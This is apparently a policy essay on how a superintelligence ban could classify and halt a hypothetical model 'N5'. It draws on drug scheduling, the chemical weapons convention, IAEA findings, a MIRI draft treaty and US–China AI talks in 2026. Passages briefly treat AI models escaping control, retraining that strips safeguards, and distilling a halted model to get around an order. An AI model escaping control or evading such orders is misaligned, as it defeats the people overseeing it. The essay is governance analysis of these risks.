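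Drug law separates its top two schedules by usefulness, and AI law can't copy that. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because hospitals need it for pain relief, although it kills far more people than most Schedule I drugs. A superintelligence might be the most useful product ever made, so the same reasoning would move it out of the strictest class. Congress could still vote to let such a system run, but the classification should ignore its benefits.

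The eight factors translate fairly well, at least on paper.

| Factor in drug law | Possible AI version | Entry for N5 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | Ability to escape control or help an attacker | Without safeguards, it completes most network-security tasks |
| Effect on the body | Results against human professionals | Wins in forty-one of fifty fields |
| State of scientific knowledge | How close the tests came to its best performance | Unknown, since scores rise with more computing power |
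| History of abuse | Past incidents | None in six weeks of internal use |
| Scope of abuse | Number of users and copies | One company, no outside users |
| Risk to public health | Harm if control fails | Possibly catastrophic, with no direct evidence |
| Dependence | Difficulty of switching it off | Northgate's engineers rely on it daily |
| Immediate precursor of a controlled drug | One known step away from superintelligence | Unclear until testers have fine-tuned it |

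The DEA's emergency power rests on the history, scope and public-health factors. For N5, those entries are "none", "no outside users" and "no direct evidence", so an emergency rule copied from drug law would probably not cover it. An emergency rule for AI should rely on what the system can do and how much harm it could cause.

The order should also take effect at once, like the 30-day hold described earlier. Thirty days' warning would give Northgate time to copy the weights or use N5 to develop a successor. DEA publishes its plans because it can't identify everyone who makes a drug, but only one company has N5. A three-year temporary order would be far too long, because at the current pace METR's time horizons would grow about a thousandfold before the order ended.

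Suppose one positive test puts the probability that N5 is superintelligent at 32%, as in the earlier example. The agency temporarily places N5 in Class 1 and runs a second, independent test with the same error rates. That test is negative, and the estimate falls to 5%, which is still too high, so N5 stays off. A third independent test is also negative, and the estimate drops to about 0.6%. The agency then moves N5 to Class 2 because of its hacking ability, and Northgate can sell it with approved safeguards. If the second test had been positive, the agency would have asked a court to extend the halt.

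While N5 is switched off, another company finishes K2, a smaller model that it trained on thousands of N5's answers. K2 contains none of N5's weights, so an order covering only those weights would miss it. A "substantially similar model" rule could cover any system that meets two conditions:

1. Its developer built it from the halted model's weights or trained it mainly on that model's answers.
2. It wins in at least nine-tenths as many fields as the halted model on the same tests.

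K2 wins in thirty-eight fields, above the cut-off of thirty-seven, so the hold on N5 would extend to K2 without a separate finding. K2's developer could contest either condition in court. Following *McFadden*, prosecutors should have to prove that the developer knew where the answers came from. A model with the same scores but an independent origin would need its own case, which leaves a gap. But without the condition on origin, one uncertain finding about N5 could shut down every comparable model in the industry.

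The Act also lets DEA control the immediate precursor of a banned drug, but forbids it to control another chemical solely because it is a precursor of that precursor. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence has no such limit. If the ban covered only systems that one specified modification would turn into a superintelligence, testers could try that modification.

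### A model is not a molecule

Fentanyl has the same chemical structure in every laboratory. According to GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), laboratories can already detect and identify newly circulating street drugs. A drug's legal status follows once a chemist has identified it.

N5 has no such fixed identity. Suppose it wins in forty-one fields with full computing power but only twenty with a tenth as much. The weights are the same in both tests, but only the first result meets the "most" requirement. Further training and new tools could also change the result. Drug law does have rules about quantity. For example, the planned 7-OH order would leave kratom leaf legal if it contains no more than 0.05% of the compound. But a pill's concentration is fixed when it is made, while an engineer can give N5 ten times the computing power by changing a setting.

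The agency should therefore classify N5 by the strongest setup a competent user could put together. The near-copy rule has to rely on origin for a similar reason. Chemical structure is at least a rough guide to a drug's effects, but models with completely different weights can behave almost identically, and a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its weights nearly unchanged.

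Evidence of harm is a harder problem. Drug officials usually learn what a substance does from overdose deaths, hospital records and police seizures. This is terrible for the victims, but officials can work this way because one new drug doesn't threaten everyone at once. A ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent the events that would supply such evidence.

MGM-16 is the closest example in drug law of acting in advance, and DEA had considerable evidence about it. DEA knew the compound was a highly potent opioid, and two closely related compounds were already on sale. AI officials could similarly use incidents involving weaker models, and the attack on Hugging Face would be an obvious one to start with. But people could still stop the systems involved, so these incidents are much better evidence that a model might try to escape control than of what would happen if a superintelligent one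 succeeded.

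## An international technical secretariat

An American halt binds Northgate but not a developer in China. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have drafted a treaty meant to close that gap.

The draft's Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. The Coalition Technical Body acts as the secretariat, tracking AI chips, monitoring training runs and testing models. The council appoints the technical body's director-general for four years and can recall her, so she would have little protection if she displeased both governments.

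The director-general can change the 10^24 and 10^22 training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this arrangement from *Article III* of an earlier version. A division with a representative from each member country classifies sensitive research as banned or as controlled, meaning the technical body reviews it. These rules would cover work on much cheaper training methods or more efficient AI chips, but not research on medical diagnosis.

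The effect of a disagreement between the two governments depends on the decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Changing a training limit permanently | The technical body, subject to veto | The old limit stays |
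| Reclassifying research | The research division, subject to veto | The old classification stays |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | The council | No inspection |
| Finding that a country broke the treaty | The council | No finding |
| Sabotaging or bombing a data centre | Any member state, with a review by the council afterwards | The state can act, and the council cannot condemn it |
| Ending the ban | The council, by amendment | The ban stays |

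For new training runs and for ending the ban, disagreement favours caution. For inspections and violations, it protects whoever is under suspicion.

### Avoiding the question, and where it returns

The draft defines superintelligence by the ability to destroy humanity, much as the Sanders–Casar bill's second definition does. Testers could not check that ability directly, but they would rarely have to, because under the draft anyone who trains above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. If Northgate trained N5 after the treaty took effect, the training run would exceed the strict limit 60-fold, and inspectors would only need to know how many operations it used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict a system's capability before training.

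This approach works less well for models that already exist. If Northgate finished N5 before the treaty took effect, the draft would forbid more than 10^23 operations of further training but would let the company keep running the model. Article I forbids deploying a superintelligence, but the draft does not assign anyone to decide whether N5 is one. That decision would presumably fall to the council, where the United States could protect an American company. The technical body can test only models that developers trained within the limits, and it does so to learn whether the limits need revising.

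Scher and colleagues judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. That is harder to believe after METR's 2026 findings on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would need a rule for existing models, and that rule would raise the whole problem of determination again.

The draft also leaves open how the ban would end. It comes with suggested conditions, such as several years of success in solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and established agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. These conditions are not in the treaty's articles, and nobody has the job of certifying them. A government unwilling to wait could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, which a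 country planning to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

### Other treaty drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also relies on a limit on computing power, as part of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The proposal in *new ai safety treaty paper out* is closer to licensing. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable.

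That lets testers make the finding, and they know far more about models than diplomats do. But the institutes would need powers that some of them lack at home. Britain's institute has no legal right to examine a model, let alone stop one. And if an American institute paused a Chinese model, the Chinese government would see the institute as a competitor, however good its evidence was.

### How chemicals join the list

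The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has run an international system of schedules, or lists, of chemicals since 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of them. The three schedules determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons.

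Any member government can propose an addition. The OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and an executive council of 41 governments must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the council supports the change, it is approved unless a member objects within another 90 days, and it takes effect 180 days later. An uncontested change takes about a year. A single government can delay a change by objecting but can't veto it, because the objection sends the question to a conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

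The members did not change the schedules until after March 2018, when someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. OPCW experts collected samples, and outside laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The OPCW did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

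In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. The council agreed in January 2019, but Russia objected and pushed its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, after changes to Russia's. Both took effect in June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal, which is slightly longer than FSOC took to designate MetLife.

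Novichoks were still illegal as weapons during the delay, because the general ban already covered them. An AI treaty could likewise ban superintelligence in general and use a list only to determine which models need inspection. A mistake on the list would then be less serious. But the general ban on chemical weapons depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, and a developer could build a superintelligence while intending no harm.

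The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, who advise the director-general but have no vote on the schedules. Before a 2013 review of the convention, the board reported that it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, had published their structures in a book five years earlier, but the board had no power to demand samples or records from the Russian government. Scientists asked to judge N5 from Northgate's publications would have the same difficulty.

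Governments also had a legitimate reason for not discussing Novichoks, since would-be poisoners can learn from a public list which chemicals work. Developers could similarly learn which methods to try from a list of banned AI research. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this with a list of *permitted* techniques for training runs above 10^22 operations. A developer whose method isn't on the list must ask the technical body, which doesn't have to publish the methods it considers dangerous.

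### Who decides that a country has broken the rules

Nuclear safeguards separate the technical finding from the political one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material, take samples and compare the results with what governments have declared. The agency's director-general passes evidence of a violation to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. The board decides by majority vote whether the facts amount to "non-compliance" and can report the country to the UN Security Council.

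In November 2003 the IAEA's director-general reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work, including uranium enrichment, for many years. The board delayed a finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It made the finding in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, after Iran had resumed some of the work it had suspended. The board had known the most important facts for 22 months, so the timing depended mainly on diplomacy.

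The board was gentler with South Korea, which admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%, close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not find the country non-compliant. South Korea's experiments were much smaller than Iran's programme, and its government cooperated, which may justify the difference. But the IAEA's statute doesn't define non-compliance, so outsiders can't tell how much South Korea's alliance with the United States helped.

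The board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Nineteen countries voted in favour, eleven abstained, and three, including Russia and China, voted against. A majority can therefore make a finding that great powers oppose. Under MIRI's draft, China's vote alone would have blocked the finding.

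### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations already has an expert body on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against the appointments, calling the panel an overreach.

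The panel's task is to review existing research and write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The first was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The mandate covers only non-military uses of AI.

The panel could not make a binding finding about N5. It has no right to examine the model, its instructions rule out recommending a halt, and General Assembly resolutions generally don't bind governments. It also reports only once a year, so it is better suited to a less urgent question, such as whether scientists broadly agree that superintelligence would be safe. Its membership would make its answer more credible abroad than one from an American academy.

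### Vetoes and inspections

MIRI's draft models its inspections of suspected sites on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the most important rule. The convention lets such an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes within 12 hours to stop it, whereas MIRI's draft requires every member of its own council to agree.

Suppose China suspects that Northgate is secretly training a successor to N5 and files a complaint. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain within five days. If the explanation is poor, China can ask for an inspection, which the United States can refuse. If the United States approves it, both governments must also accept the inspectors. Neither the technical body nor any other country can overrule a refusal at either stage.

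Copying the convention's rule would help, but it might not be enough. No government has requested a challenge inspection from the OPCW, probably because a government whose accusation turned out to be wrong would be embarrassed and could expect a request in return. An AI treaty should therefore let the technical body itself start a fixed number of inspections each year, at sites it picks at random, so that being inspected doesn't imply being accused.

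The rule for pausing a training run could change in the same way. MIRI's technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but either government can veto the order. The treaty could instead keep the pause in force until both governments agree to lift it. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule, under which a ruling on a dispute stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. However, the United States blocked that system by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. If the council had to appoint the head of the technical body by consensus, either government could weaken an AI treaty by keeping the post empty.

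### Inspectors as spies

A Chinese inspector at Northgate would read the training code, whereas the American and Russian officers who inspected each other's missile bases for decades mostly counted and measured objects. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but an expert could still remember good ideas from the code. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, so a French developer would have to show its methods to the two countries most able to exploit them.

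Governments have misused inspections. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government can also use fear of spying as an excuse to keep inspectors out. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors assigned to it, as its agreement with the agency allowed. Inspectors from third countries might reduce both problems, but few people outside the United States and China have built frontier models.

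The OPCW checks laboratory work by dividing a sample between laboratories in different countries, so that no single government controls the result. This method is also hard to copy, because sending N5's weights to laboratories in three countries would give each of them a working copy of a possible superintelligence. The testers would have to travel to the model instead. Governments could separately choose two teams to bring their own questions to Northgate's site, and the secretariat could publish both results.

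### Hidden data centres and national intelligence

The treaty's timetable may also be too slow to catch a breach of the training limits. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters equivalent to 16 or fewer H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. At full theoretical speed, 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden data centre just below that size, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, would cross the limit in about three days, but the accused government has five days to explain itself. Training another N5 there would take almost six months, so the timetable could be fast enough to catch a very large violation.

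If the council is deadlocked, Article XII lets a government act on its own when it has "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence. The government judges that evidence itself. It should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first, but in an emergency it can go straight to cyberattacks or air strikes. It must publish its reasons once security permits. Other members agree not to treat a measured attack as provocation. The draft would therefore let one country's intelligence agency make a determination that could lead to an attack, even though the technical body needs the council's consent to inspect a building.

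National intelligence assessments can be badly wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA's director-general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month anyway, and later searches confirmed that the inspectors were right.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective action. Israel attacked the day after the IAEA board's vote, and the United States bombed Iranian sites nine days later. The board had not authorised force, and the agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The strikes damaged the facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Strikes on AI facilities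 would leave even more uncertainty about what remained, because a government expecting an attack could copy a model's weights to another site in hours.

No treaty can stop a frightened nuclear power from acting on its own intelligence reports. But the treaty could require a government to submit its evidence to the technical body before attacking and wait, say, 48 hours for a published opinion, unless it could show that the danger would arrive sooner. The opinion would not bind anyone, but it would let other governments distinguish a real emergency from a pretext.

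### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks concern the systems a ban would cover. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

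In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the US and China to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one.

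The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

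MIRI proposes that governments work toward its treaty in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most capable systems and give notice of large training runs. Negotiations on verifiable limits would come later. The incident channel resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has publicly promised the disclosures that would make it useful for finding a superintelligence.

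Political conditions do not favor much more than a technical secretariat. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

Sharing test methods is a modest step, but it could help if the American and Chinese governments ever disagreed about a system like N5. Testers in both countries could run the same fifty-field test on their own models, without exchanging any weights, and agree in advance on how to count doubtful answers and how much computing power to allow. Both governments would then at least know how to interpret the results.
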